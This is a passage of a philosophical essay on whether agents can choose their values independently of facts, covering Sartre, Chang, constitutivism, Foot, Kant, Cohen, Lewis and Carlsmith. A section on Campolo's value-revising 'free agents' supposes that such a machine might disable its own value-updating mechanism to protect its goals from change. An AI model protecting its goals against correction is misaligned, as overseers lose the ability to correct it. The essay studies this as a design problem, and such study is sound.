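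Walden (2011), in *One and the Same Reason*, accepts that the series has no end, and thinks reason would lose something important if it had one. Walden holds that reason requires us to test our judgements from ever more points of view, and that we have some reason to give up a judgement if it would not survive from a new one. The testing never finishes, because there is no complete collection of points of view. If reflection only checked an agent's attitudes against a fixed set of higher attitudes, then once they all fitted together, the agent could no longer ask whether the whole set was right. People who started with different sets would also reach different answers.

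This picture of inquiry is attractive, but the student has a train to catch and the keeper's oil is running out, so both must act on the values they have at the time. Disagreement is also a weak guide, because it gives both the fanatic and his critics some reason to reconsider without showing which of them should change.

### Taylor's objection

Charles Taylor thinks that Sartre's own example of a student torn between his mother and his country refutes Sartre. The student faces a terrible dilemma because both have a claim on him, whatever he decides. If his choice created these claims, he could end his distress at any moment by declaring one of them void. He could also turn whether to buy an ice cream into a terrible dilemma. The student can do neither, so Taylor concludes that the student's choice did not create the claims.

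Taylor also denies that a groundless choice is a choice of values. Middelkoop (2020), in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*, explains that Taylor distinguishes simple weighing from "strong evaluation". In simple weighing, a person asks which option would best satisfy their desires. In strong evaluation, the person judges the desires themselves, and might find one noble and another petty. Someone who chooses without grounds has acted, but has not judged anything to be worthier than anything else.

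Cohen offers two replies to Taylor on Sartre's behalf. The first is that Taylor assumes a self that already has values before it chooses, whereas Sartre thought a person is nothing until they choose. This does not explain why the student is so distressed. In the second, better reply, Cohen suggests that the student did not choose the two claims, but can and must now choose to reject one of them. People would then resort to radical choice occasionally, when their reasons are evenly matched.

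But this gives up the idea that all value comes from choice, because the claims existed before the student chose between them. It is also doubtful that he can make either claim disappear by rejecting it. If he leaves for England, he will presumably still owe his mother letters and feel that he has wronged her, so her claim will remain even though he chose against it.

According to Taylor, people who question their deepest values have no fixed yardstick, but that does not make every answer acceptable. They try to put into words an unformed sense of what is important, and better words may lead them to see their situation differently. Middelkoop points out that Taylor does not adequately defend his assumption that no yardstick is correct for everyone. Still, Taylor's account describes well how the student might deliberate before deciding, which Sartre's lecture hardly mentions.

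### Values that come with an identity

If the student did not create the two claims, they may come from his being a son and a Frenchman. The British philosopher Alan Montefiore, who belonged to a prominent Jewish family, considered this question about his own identity. Some people hold that being born a Jew brings certain obligations, so that a person's values are rooted in the facts of who they are. Others hold that each person must decide for themselves what, if anything, these facts require. Oxford philosophers of Hare's generation generally took the second view, which would have been awkward to explain to a family that took the first.

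The disagreement is partly about words. If "son" means only a male child, the student needs a further premise to conclude that he has a duty. If the word also covers what sons owe their mothers, the duty follows, but the statement that he is a son is no longer purely factual. The student could refuse to use the word in this richer sense, but he could not stop his mother and neighbours from using it and seeing him as a son who left.

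The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that people could not become autonomous without a biological and social background that fixes some of their needs. Cohen replies that people may need such a background to develop autonomy, yet be able to stand back from all of it later. Even if Cohen is right, the identity they stand back from is usually one they did not choose. The first of Montefiore's views seems to be right about this. But this does not show that the obligations are genuine, because a family can bring up a child to feel obliged to continue a feud.

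### When reasons run out

Ruth Chang gives choice a smaller role than Sartre does. In *Grounding practical normativity* (Chang, 2013), she defends what she calls hybrid voluntarism. On this view, some reasons are given to us, whatever we decide. When these do not favour one option over another, we can create further reasons by an act of will. She compares this with naming a baby. If you name your son Winston, that is his name because you chose it, and there was no earlier fact about his name for you to discover.

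Chang's main example is love. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang, 2013), she imagines that you have been seeing Harry on and off for several years. You could reasonably either commit yourself to him or not. If you do, his need for a kidney becomes a special reason for you to give him one of yours. You can make this commitment privately, without Harry knowing, so it isn't a promise. Committing yourself means willing his needs to be reasons for you, and under the right conditions they become reasons.

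Chang's view fits the student's case better than Sartre's. His mother and his country both give him reasons before he chooses, which explains why the dilemma is real. If he commits himself to his mother, her needs count for more in his deliberation, and he may then have most reason to stay. He can make this commitment without judging that staying is better, so he needs no further standard and the regress doesn't start. The view also excludes some choices. Chang accepts that a person can commit to a project of serial murder, but the reasons against murder already settle the question, so this commitment cannot make murder reasonable.

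In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang adds that the view explains why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach. She thinks passive facts about their psychology do not explain this very well.

It is less clear that the act of will itself creates the reason. Committing to Harry usually changes other things too, such as your plans, your feelings and what he expects. These changes might explain the new reasons without any special power of the will. To separate the two explanations, we need a commitment that changes nothing else. Chang mentions one when she says you could commit to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room. Most people would probably doubt that this gives you much reason to offer him a kidney. She can answer that the right conditions are missing, but then those conditions, rather than the will, may explain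 most of why the reasons exist in other cases. She acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that the ability to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious.

### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard questions the assumption behind the regress that an agent must either already have a value or adopt it without grounds. She studies "aspiration", her term for the process in which people work to acquire a value they do not yet fully have.

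A student who finds symphonies dull might take a class in classical music because she suspects that she is missing something and wants to hear what other people hear. Callard says that she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only in part. Wanting only a good grade would be an ordinary reason, based on a value she already held, and if she already loved the music she would not need the class. She may have to bribe herself with chocolate to keep listening, though she knows that this is not the right reason to listen. She considers her present appreciation defective and expects to understand later what she was trying to learn.

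The standard that guides her is therefore the value of music itself, which she sees dimly at first and then more clearly. This is a convincing description of how people come to love music, and probably of how many become parents or scholars. It answers the regress best if the music really is worth hearing. A recruit to a violent sect may also begin with a dim sense of something important, work hard to feel it, and look back on an earlier self as blind. The two experiences may be very hard to tell apart from the inside.

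The student in occupied France, by contrast, already appreciates both his mother's need and his country's. More aspiration might deepen his understanding of each without helping him rank them.

### Standards that every agent has

There may be some values that an agent has no need to choose, because it could not be an agent without them. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, traces its popularity mostly to the work of Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. The argument has four steps:

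1. Some activities have standards that a person must follow in order to take part at all. Someone who systematically ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess.
2. Being an agent is an activity with standards, or a constitutive aim, of its own.
3. People can decline to play chess, but they cannot decline to be agents, because declining is something that agents do.
4. So the standards of agency are binding on every agent, whatever else it values.

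Korsgaard holds that an agent has to constitute itself. A person who is merely moved by their desires is not acting, so an agent must unify itself by acting on principles it can endorse. She argues that this ultimately commits every agent to Kant's moral law. For Velleman, the constitutive aim is self-understanding: agents try to do what makes sense to them given what they know about themselves. If either is right, the regress ends at an aim that nobody chose but that is not arbitrary.

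David Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that agency has such an aim and asks why anyone should care. In *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch, 2006), he imagines someone who admits that Korsgaard may have described agents correctly but is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the constitutive aim. The rules of chess bind only those who have a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason would have to come from outside agency.

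The usual reply is that the shmagent is already an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, contrasts agency with chess. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether chess is worth the time, but people who consider whether to be agents are weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone contemplating suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and so is still following the standards of agency. Something that did not care about reasons could not ask for one. If it produced the words of Enoch's challenge, Ferrero says, it would be like a parrot reciting them.

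Enoch responds that someone might be unable to leave the game and yet play it under protest, without accepting its aim. Ferrero compares this with someone forced to play chess at gunpoint, who moves the pieces correctly but does not care about winning. That person is only pretending to play. But pretending is an intentional act, so someone who pretends to be an agent really is one.

Ferrero's reply seems to work against anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent. He admits that it disarms one kind of sceptic without refuting them. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists do not need to find a reason to be an agent, because agency could give agents reasons to act even without one, much as parents have reasons to feed their children even if they had no particular reason to have children.

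How much these standards limit the choice of values is a separate question, and Ferrero does not try to derive moral rules from them. Velleman's aim of self-understanding, for example, need not lead to a recognisably moral life, since the consistent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer may understand himself perfectly. Korsgaard's conclusion would exclude him, but it requires a much richer idea of agency. Walden also tries to derive more from agency, arguing that people jointly create what agency is and so must negotiate with one another over how to live.

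The more a definition of agency requires, the more easily something can be effective without being an agent. Ferrero's definition includes the ability to give and ask for reasons. A machine might predict, plan and fill the world with paperclips without being able to do this. It would be a real shmagent, and it would not ask philosophical questions. Ferrero accepts that beings indifferent to the standards of agency can exist and rightly says that they do not threaten constitutivism, though they could still threaten people.

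### A machine that revises its values

Michele Campolo has proposed a design for artificial agents that would reason about their values as people do. Campolo calls them free agents, meaning that they would think independently, though their developers could still restrict what they do. Campolo thinks that an agent that just follows a moral code relies on its designers' understanding of good and bad, has none of its own, and would preserve its designers' mistakes. Campolo hopes that a free agent built 500 years ago would have objected to witch-hunts.

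The design has three parts. The agent builds a model of the world, which works like a map of possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. An evaluation gives each state a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The agent also has a mental workspace, where it learns to reason by trial and error. The designers choose the starting numbers, but the agent's reasoning can change them. A mechanical lighthouse keeper might start by giving a lit lamp 10 and a fuelled rescue boat 4, and later swap the numbers after thinking about what lighthouses are for.

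An agent could reach a conclusion about what is good without changing its numbers. To show how a conclusion could affect behaviour, Campolo describes a robot with ordinary rules for action and a separately stored belief that yellow is the most important colour. A simple mechanism looks for conflicts between the two and replaces any conflicting rule with an action that fits the belief, so the robot puts on yellow shoes instead of red ones. In a free agent, beliefs about value would come from the agent's own reasoning instead of a programmer's arbitrary choice.

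This mechanism is an engineered version of the connection between moral judgement and motivation that internalists think is necessary. It shows that engineers could build a machine with or without that connection. The machine might also disable the mechanism, because as long as the starting numbers guide its behaviour, it has the usual reason to protect its goals from change. Campolo expects the machine to leave the mechanism alone unless the mechanism conflicts strongly with the starting evaluation, which is when the designers would most want it to work.

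The regress also returns in a practical form. Designers who don't choose the machine's final values still choose its starting values, its environment and how it revises its values, and all of these affect the values it ends up with. Campolo suggests testing how much these choices matter by giving agents different starting points and environments and seeing whether their values converge. The agents would need to learn separately, because if they had all read the same books, their agreement might only reflect that shared influence.

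## Whether an agent can depart from its nature

An agent's departure from its nature can mean three things. The agent departs from the causes of its values if it comes to care about something that neither evolution nor its training favoured. It departs from the facts about its kind if it rejects the way of life that suits creatures like itself. It departs from all facts only if it holds some value that does not rest on any fact, so that no discovery could undermine it. A machine that reasoned its way to values its designers never chose would have departed from the causes of its values, but it might still have to live as a machine of its kind, and its new values might still rest on facts.

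### Huxley against the cosmic process

In 1893 the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave a lecture in Oxford called *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries believed that the struggle for existence had perfected animals and plants, and that people should therefore let it perfect society. Huxley blamed this belief on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and the microscopic life that turns snow red.

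Huxley accepted that people's moral feelings had evolved, but argued that their immoral feelings had evolved too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how both tendencies arose, but it gives no new reason to prefer either. Huxley contrasted the "cosmic process", in which the strongest and most self-assertive tread down the weak, with an "ethical process", which demands self-restraint and tries to make as many people as possible fit to survive. In his view, a society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it or withdrawing from the world, as he thought Indian ascetics and some Stoics had done.

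He thought people would struggle against their inborn nature for as long as the world lasts, because millions of years had shaped it. But people had turned a relative of the wolf into a guardian of sheep, and he hoped that intelligence could do something similar with the savage instincts of civilised men.

Huxley conceded in a note that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, just as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. Love and fear make individuals restrain themselves even among birds and mammals that live in groups.

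The American philosopher John Dewey developed this point into an objection in 1898, in an article also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley had compared society to a garden, where the weeds return as soon as the gardener stops working. Dewey agreed that the garden needs constant work, but he thought the gardener was using one part of nature, such as sunlight and water, to control another part, rather than fighting nature. He thought the same was true of motives, because the impulses that people inherit, even those of "the tiger and the ape", are the material of all their acts, good and bad. A reformer who gives up comfort and reputation for a cause, for example, needs more self-assertion than other people.

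Dewey was right that rebels have to use motives they already have, but they may still depart from what produced those motives. Natural selection favoured parental affection because it kept the parents' own young alive, yet the same affection can lead someone to adopt a stranger's child, which does nothing for the adopter's genes.

Dewey went further and concluded that the fittest really are the best, because the conditions that people now have to fit include society, with its habits and ideals. He imagined the leader of an early tribe arguing that it should not kill its sick and old members, because caring for them would teach the tribe foresight and loyalty, which would help it win wars. The example shows that kindness can be an advantage, but not that every advantageous trait is good. In a society built on slavery, the person who best fitted its habits and demands might be a contented slave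 owner. Dewey added that people must be fit for future changes, but a society can change for the worse.

### Reason that evolved for something else

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that reason has taken people much further from what selection favoured. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer wrote that reason "can master our genes". Thirty years later, in Project Syndicate's *Are Humans Getting Better*, he recalled the book's claim that people had gradually extended moral concern from the tribe to the nation, then to all human beings, and finally to animals. We might have expected selection alone to produce creatures that cared only about themselves and their relatives.

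De Lazari-Radek and Singer turned this thought into an answer to Street, who argued that selection has distorted value judgements too much for realists to trust them. They draw on two principles that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered self-evident. Davies (2015) sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. From the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's.
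2. A rational being ought to aim at the good in general, not just at one part of it.
3. So each person ought to give other people's good as much weight as their own, unless it is smaller or harder to bring about. This is the principle of universal benevolence.
4. Selection would not have favoured belief in this principle for its own sake, because anyone who fully acted on it would give no extra weight to their own survival or to their children's.
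5. Selection did favour the ability to reason. A general ability is more likely to evolve than one that reaches only useful truths, so it will also reach some useless ones. Believing Fermat's last theorem never helped anyone to survive, but people proved it with abilities that did.

They conclude that reason can show universal benevolence to be true. The belief that we owe more to ourselves and our relatives is less justified, because natural selection would have produced it whether or not it was true.

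In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) replies that even a morality as radical as this seems to build on feelings and dispositions that selection favoured. He adds that universal benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good equally but does not specify what anyone's good is. To apply it, people need further beliefs, such as that pain is bad. Few beliefs are easier to explain by selection, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits favouring one's own children, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad, and people could then no longer use universal benevolence to decide what to do.

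De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if selection can explain every theory of well-being, no theory gains an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they learned that someone had brainwashed them all into admiring him, they should not simply resume their disagreement. The comparison is strong, though a realist could still defend the belief that pain is bad in some other way, such as by pointing to what pain feels like. But parents might then defend their special concern for their children similarly.

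Davies finds a gap between the first two steps and the third. Everyone's good would be equally important even if nobody's good had any importance from the point of view of the universe. In that case, aiming at the good in general would not require anyone to help other people.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) points out that selection would not have favoured pure egoism either, since egoists neglect their children. Egoism therefore passes the evolutionary test about as well as universal benevolence. Crisp has nevertheless become more doubtful about egoism. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings waste what is valuable for no reason, and another where they willingly sacrifice their own good for others. He would question the rationality only of the wasteful beings.

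These objections make it doubtful that people have used reason to discover a moral truth that selection could not have led them to. They do less to weaken the idea that people can depart from what selection favoured. Sympathy evolved among relatives, but people may extend it to strangers by reasoning about what makes relatives special. Those who give a kidney to someone they have never met have probably departed from what selection favoured in this way, whether or not the principle of universal benevolence is true.

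### How a species lives

Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that what is good in a living thing follows from how its species lives. Oaks need deep roots to stand upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. The same is true of a honeybee that finds nectar but does not perform the dance that directs other bees to it.

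Such statements are not about averages, so "cats have four legs" is true even if an accident leaves some cats with three. Foot used "good" to mean that an animal has what it needs to live the life of its kind, not that it has whatever helps it to spread its genes.

Foot thought that the same pattern holds for people, although the human good is much more complicated. People need to be able to rely on one another without using force, so keeping promises is part of living well as a human being, much as hunting together is part of living well as a wolf. In one of her examples, a Russian explorer had promised a servant never to photograph him. The explorer was tempted to take a picture while the man slept, but kept his word. Foot thought breaking the promise would have been a defect in the explorer, even if the servant never found out.

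Cottingham's *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls* had already raised a difficulty for views of this kind in 1983. It criticised Mary Midgley's attempt to derive the human good from facts about what people want and need. Bullies want to torment the weak, and Cottingham saw nothing good about that, even if they enjoy it. Needs look more promising, because it is normally good for people to get what they need, but a need is always a need *for* something. Someone who has taken a poison whose only antidote is caviar, for example, needs caviar to stay alive. An account of the human good based on survival alone would be very thin, so the naturalist has to ask what people need for a happy or fulfilled life.

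It is hard to say what a fulfilled life is without already having views about what is good. Foot could rightly reply that botanists do not need a theory of value to recognise a flourishing oak, but oaks have far fewer ways to live than people do. Monks, soldiers and mothers of six may all claim to be flourishing, and we do not seem able to use biology to judge between them.

### The wolf that could reason

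The philosopher John McDowell published the best-known objection to using human nature in this way in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), an essay for a volume in Foot's honour. He imagined a wolf that acquires reason. An ordinary wolf joins the hunt because doing so comes naturally to it. The reasoning wolf can picture doing something else, such as sleeping through the hunt and taking a share of the meat afterwards, so it asks why it should hunt with the pack.

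"Wolves need to cooperate" is a statement about the species. It does not imply that this particular wolf needs to cooperate, just as "human beings have thirty-two teeth" does not imply that your neighbour has thirty-two. And once a creature can reason about its impulses, they no longer determine what it does. Even if the wolf accepted that its nature inclined it to hunt, it could still ask whether that was a reason to hunt.

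The example shows that learning how one's kind lives does not by itself give a reasoning creature a reason to live that way. It does not show that the lazy wolf is a perfectly good wolf, that it would be right to stay behind, or that its question has no answer. McDowell did not think reasoning creatures are free to value anything at all. He held that a good upbringing gives people a "second nature", through which they come to recognise reasons for acting. They can criticise any of these reasons, but only by relying on others, like sailors who repair their ship at sea.

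Foot's defenders have two main answers. One is that a wolf with reason would no longer be an ordinary wolf, so facts about how ordinary wolves live would not apply to its kind, whereas human beings are already reasoning animals. The other comes from Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed a view close to Foot's. She held that the characteristic human way of life is to do what one can rightly see reason to do. Facts about how most people behave would then have no special authority.

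The other answer, Foot's own, is that reasoning about what to do can be good or defective, as eyesight can. On her view, people who don't see a promise as a reason to keep it are reasoning badly, and it makes no sense for them to demand a further reason to act on good reasons.

Both answers seem to weaken the constraint they are meant to defend. If people live well by doing what they *rightly* see reason to do, we need to know which reasons are good, and we may not be able to learn that from a description of the species. Foot could say that a good human reasoner takes account of what human beings need from one another. The wolf would then ask why it should aim to be a good reasoner in that sense. Foot's reply that this question makes no sense is convincing only if the facts about human life already determine what good reasoning is.

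*Evolution to Autonomy* argues that human nature evolved towards autonomy. People can choose among many responses only because of particular facts about their bodies, including a grasping hand, a low larynx and a long childhood. If this is right, people who reject an inherited way of life have not really departed from human nature, because they are using the capacity that most distinguishes humans. This view gives grounds for condemning anything that prevents people from becoming autonomous. But a capable swindler may be as autonomous as a doctor, and, as Huxley's example of lichens illustrates, evolving towards something does not make it good.

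None of this applies to a mechanical lighthouse keeper, because it belongs to no species. Its designers gave it a purpose, and it is defective by that standard if it lets the lamp go out. But if it can reason, it can ask the wolf's question about that purpose too.

### Kant on deciding

Immanuel Kant thought that morality could not rest on facts about human nature, because it would then bind only creatures that shared that nature. He argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that moral requirements apply to every rational being, and that a rational being has to regard itself as free of natural causes, and its reason as directing itself, when it judges and acts. If it believed that an outside influence was steering its judgement, it would have to credit the conclusion to that influence and not to its own reason.

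Kant accepted that human actions have causes. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we knew enough about a man's mind and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still say that he was free. He argued that natural causes govern people as they appear in experience, but may not govern them as they are in themselves. He thought people have to assume they are free in this sense in order to act, though they cannot know it.

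We can find his claim persuasive without accepting this theory of two standpoints. Suppose an engineer shows the lighthouse keeper a reliable prediction that it will light the lamp tonight. The keeper can't use the prediction to decide whether to light the lamp, because it still has to consider whether doing so is worth the oil. Sartre's view that facts about a person always leave something to choose owes much to this idea.

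But regarding oneself as free does not make one free. The keeper needs to believe only that what it does tonight depends on what it decides, not that its decision has no cause. This belief could be true even if its training ultimately caused the decision.

Crisp has come to think that the idea of free will is incoherent, and suggests that philosophers could manage without talking about actions and reasons. Instead of saying that you have a reason to free a prisoner, we could say that it would be better if the prisoner were no longer suffering in a cell. An observer may be able to talk this way, but it is harder to see how the person holding the key could, since they can agree about what would be better and still have to decide whether to open the door.

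Kant's argument therefore shows that knowing the causes of a decision cannot replace making it. It does not show that the decision should ignore facts, and the keeper should still check how much oil it has. We need a separate argument, about what supports values, to show that a value can be independent of every fact.

### A principle that rests on no fact

G. A. Cohen gave such an argument in "Facts and Principles" (2003). For Cohen, a principle is a general statement about what people ought to do. Most people support at least some of their principles with facts, and he asked how a fact can support a principle.

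1. Suppose someone thinks that people ought to keep their promises, and gives as a reason the fact that people can carry out their projects only if others keep promises to them.
2. This fact supports the principle only if people's projects matter. A further principle therefore explains the support, namely that we ought to help people carry out their projects.
3. The further principle does not depend on the fact about promises. If people turned out to manage perfectly well without promises, the rule about promises would lose its support, but their projects could matter as much as before.
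4. The further principle may rest on another fact, perhaps that people are happy only when they pursue projects of their own. In that case a still more basic principle explains why this fact matters, such as the principle that we ought to promote happiness.
5. The series cannot go on for ever, because nobody's reasons for a principle consist of infinitely many others. It must end in a principle that rests on no fact.

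Cohen limited this claim to people who clearly grasp what their principles are and why they hold them. He was not describing how people discover principles, since someone might recognise a basic principle only after years of experience. The argument also doesn't depend on Hume's law. Even if some fact did entail a principle, the statement "if this is a fact, people ought to do that" would hold whatever the facts were.

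One of Cohen's targets was John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. They know general facts about economics and psychology, and Rawls accepted that the principles of justice they choose depend on these facts. If Cohen is right, principles chosen this way cannot be the most basic ones.

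Rawls's defenders can reply that Cohen's conclusion is too easy to satisfy, because any principle that depends on facts can be made independent of them by putting the facts into an "if" clause. "People ought to keep promises" depends on how people live, but "if people live in a certain way, they ought to keep promises" does not. Cohen would welcome such principles, since he never claimed that basic principles have to be simple or unconditional. But this means a principle can be free of facts in his sense even if it was written with one particular world in mind.

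Miriam Ronzoni and Laura Valentini argued in 2008 that Cohen and Rawls were answering different questions. Cohen's argument concerns the logical structure of a set of principles, whereas followers of Rawls ask how people can justify principles to one another without assuming there are moral truths to discover. A set of principles may end in one that rests on no fact, but people still have to find grounds for accepting it, and they may need facts to do so.

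Another reply rejects the fifth step by denying that justification forms a chain. Rawls thought that people justify their views by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, so no principle has to come last. But if every principle depends on some fact, Rawls's defenders still have to explain why those facts matter, and it is hard to see how they could do so without a principle that would hold even if the facts were different.

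Rawls's defenders could also accept Cohen's argument. They might say that their most basic principle is that people ought to live by rules that free and equal persons would choose, and that this principle holds whatever the facts are. They and Cohen would then disagree only about the word "justice". Suppose talented people will work harder only for higher pay, and their extra work benefits the poorest. Rawls's principles allow the higher pay as just. Cohen thought it might be a sensible policy, but that a sensible rule for regulating society need not be a principle of justice.

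Cohen's argument is persuasive about people who support their principles with reasons, but it gives them less independence than it may seem to. They still need facts to apply their basic principles, and evolution or training may have caused them to hold those principles. The argument also doesn't show which basic principles are true, if any are, since "make as many paperclips as possible" rests on no fact either.

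### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis thought that people who reject all inherited values lose their freedom by doing so. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he used the Chinese word "Tao" for an objective moral law that he believed cultures everywhere had recognised. He then imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations would care about. He called the few people who would hold this power the conditioners.

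Lewis argued that teachers in the past handed on values they had to obey themselves, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. They could not rely on duty for guidance, because they would have to decide whether people should keep a sense of duty. Only their impulses would be left, and Lewis expected the desire for pleasure to prevail. He concluded that their attempt to conquer nature would leave them under its control.

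Carlsmith takes this seriously because advanced AI might put some people in a similar position, perhaps within this generation. He grants that losing sight of an objective moral law would be a disaster if there is one, and he wants people to remain able to notice it. But he rejects Lewis's suggestion that the alternative is tyranny and slavery. If no such law exists, believing in one will not free anybody, and rulers who wrongly think they have its authority may be harder to correct.

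Carlsmith uses an example to dispute Lewis's assumption that later generations become less free when an earlier one chooses their values. Someone can create either Alice, who wants paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and whoever is created will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. The creator picks Bob, knowing that he will choose joy. In Carlsmith's view, Bob is still free because he can think for as long as he likes and nobody is forcing him. He could make paperclips, but he does not want to. His freedom lies in his own motives and reasoning, whether a person or blind nature produced them. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes.

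On this view, being trained by a predecessor to love the lamp makes the lighthouse keeper no less free than coming to love it by chance would. But Carlsmith thinks it matters a great deal how one agent influences another. Creating Bob is different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain while she sleeps. He worries that training AI systems may sometimes resemble the break-in, because developers repeatedly alter a system that may already have its own values.

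Carlsmith also admits that Lewis has found a real problem for people who do not believe in objective values, who need a way to distinguish moral argument from conditioning. He appeals to consent, to whether people understand what they are getting into, and to the method used. He is happy for others to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. These tests work less well for small children, who have no settled values to consult, so parents have to shape their values to some extent.

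Carlsmith answers the charge about impulse by saying that Lewis left out most of what people care about. People who regard values as natural phenomena can still love joy, beauty and one another. If science made it possible for them to love rocks and cruelty instead, they could refuse because they would then create a world of rocks and cruelty. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to judge whether to keep that love. Carlsmith accepts this, because he thinks that people without an objective moral law have to use their values to judge their values, and can do so without confusion.

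This refutes the claim that only impulse would be left, since a considered refusal to give up what one loves is not an impulse. It does not show that what these people love is worth loving, because a paperclip maximiser could refuse to love joy for the same kind of reason.

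## Reasons for keeping values within the facts

An agent that can depart from the facts may still have good reasons not to. It might drop a goal because the goal is impossible to reach, because reaching it would require giving up too much, or because it adopted the goal by mistake. Each of these arguments also needs a premise about what is worth having. People who use the argument often leave that premise out, so the conclusion about values seems to follow from the fact alone.

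### What an agent can do

Suppose ships still need the lamp, winter lasts 90 nights and the oil will last 60. If "ought" implies "can", as Mavrodes's counterexample to Hume's law assumes, the keeper has no duty to light the lamp on all 90 nights.

To conclude that the keeper should stop *valuing* a lamp lit all winter, we need the further premise that agents ought not to hold values they cannot fulfil. The philosopher George Wall makes a similar point about norms in *A Fact Is a Fact Is a Fact*. We can reject a norm because it requires something the laws of nature rule out only by assuming that an adequate norm must be possible to follow, and this assumption is also a norm.

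One reason to accept the further premise is that an unreachable value may be useless for making decisions. Say the logbooks show that 30 of the nights will be stormy and 60 calm. A ship has a 10% chance of passing on a stormy night and a 1% chance on a calm one. If the keeper gives a lamp lit every night a value of 1 and anything less a value of 0, every plan it can carry out scores 0. If it instead values each ship the lamp guides, some plans score higher than others.

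| Nights lit | Average ships guided in storms | Average ships guided in calm | Total | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 (impossible) | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 30 stormy, 30 calm | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 20 stormy, 40 calm | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graded value also ranks the impossible plan first, so the keeper can still want 90 nights of light while knowing that the shortage means losing 0.3 ships on average. The all-or-nothing value is useless because it does not distinguish between the achievable plans, not because its goal is impossible.

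The rule of getting as close as possible to the ideal is not much better, since both of the 60-night plans fall 30 nights short of "every night". Curzer (2023) asks why people should try to approximate an ideal at all, when they could aim at being "pretty darn good". Coming close can even do harm. A lamp that burns two nights in three might lead to more shipwrecks than no lamp would, if captains steer nearer the rocks because they expect to see it. Daniel Russell (2023) gives ideals of character a more modest role. They show what would count as doing better, but people need practical intelligence to work out what that involves in their own circumstances.

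The philosopher Owen Flanagan proposed in *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991) that a moral theory should prescribe only character, decision-making and behaviour that are "possible, or are perceived to be possible, for creatures like us". The rule is quoted in *The Complexities of Morality*, a review of the book in First Things. The reviewer doubts that it excludes much, since moral teachers hardly ever concede that everyone perceives their ideal as impossible. Christianity may also break the rule on purpose, because it tells people to be perfect and teaches that nobody is. The words "perceived to be" also let in any ideal that people wrongly believe they can live up to, so the rule does not even keep ideals within the facts.

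David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has to do what they are unable to do. But he thinks people are able to do a great deal they never will. He defines a person as able to do something exactly when they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, points out that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he is not going to.

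Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill would succeed if he tried and kept trying, so he is able to do it, and his selfishness does not excuse him. If every other human being offered the same excuse, it would fail for each of them too. Estlund concludes that a theory of justice can require people to be less selfish than human nature will ever allow.

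Wiens (2015) replies that motives can limit what justice demands, at least when people sincerely try to overcome a failing and do not succeed. Estlund answers that being unable to bring yourself to do something does not entail being unable to do it. His definition supports him, since people who give up have not shown that they would have failed if they had carried on. But the example of Bill is persuasive largely because selfishness is a fault. Plato's ideal city required parents to give up their infants for the community to raise. If parents could not bring themselves to do this, most of us would question the requirement before we blamed the parents. Estlund himself says that some motivational inabilities are morally objectionable and others are not. To decide whether an inability counts against a standard, we therefore have to evaluate the motive, not just establish that everyone shares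 it.

Estlund thinks people should take the facts into account when making plans. He discusses Joseph Carens's idea of an economy in which everyone works to earn as much as possible and taxes then make all incomes equal. A society that lived this way might be just, but setting up the institutions would be a disaster if people then stopped working hard. In a smaller example, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it, but he will never write it if he accepts. Many people think he should turn it down, but he would still be failing to do what he ought to do.

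Feasibility is a strong reason to keep plans within the facts, but a much weaker reason to keep values there. Estlund compares asking why anyone should hold a standard that nobody will meet with asking why anyone studies cosmology. He thinks an informed concern about justice is part of being a good person, even when it has no practical use. Those who disagree can still accept his distinction between standards and proposals, which resembles Cohen's distinction between principles of justice and rules for regulating society.

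### What an end costs

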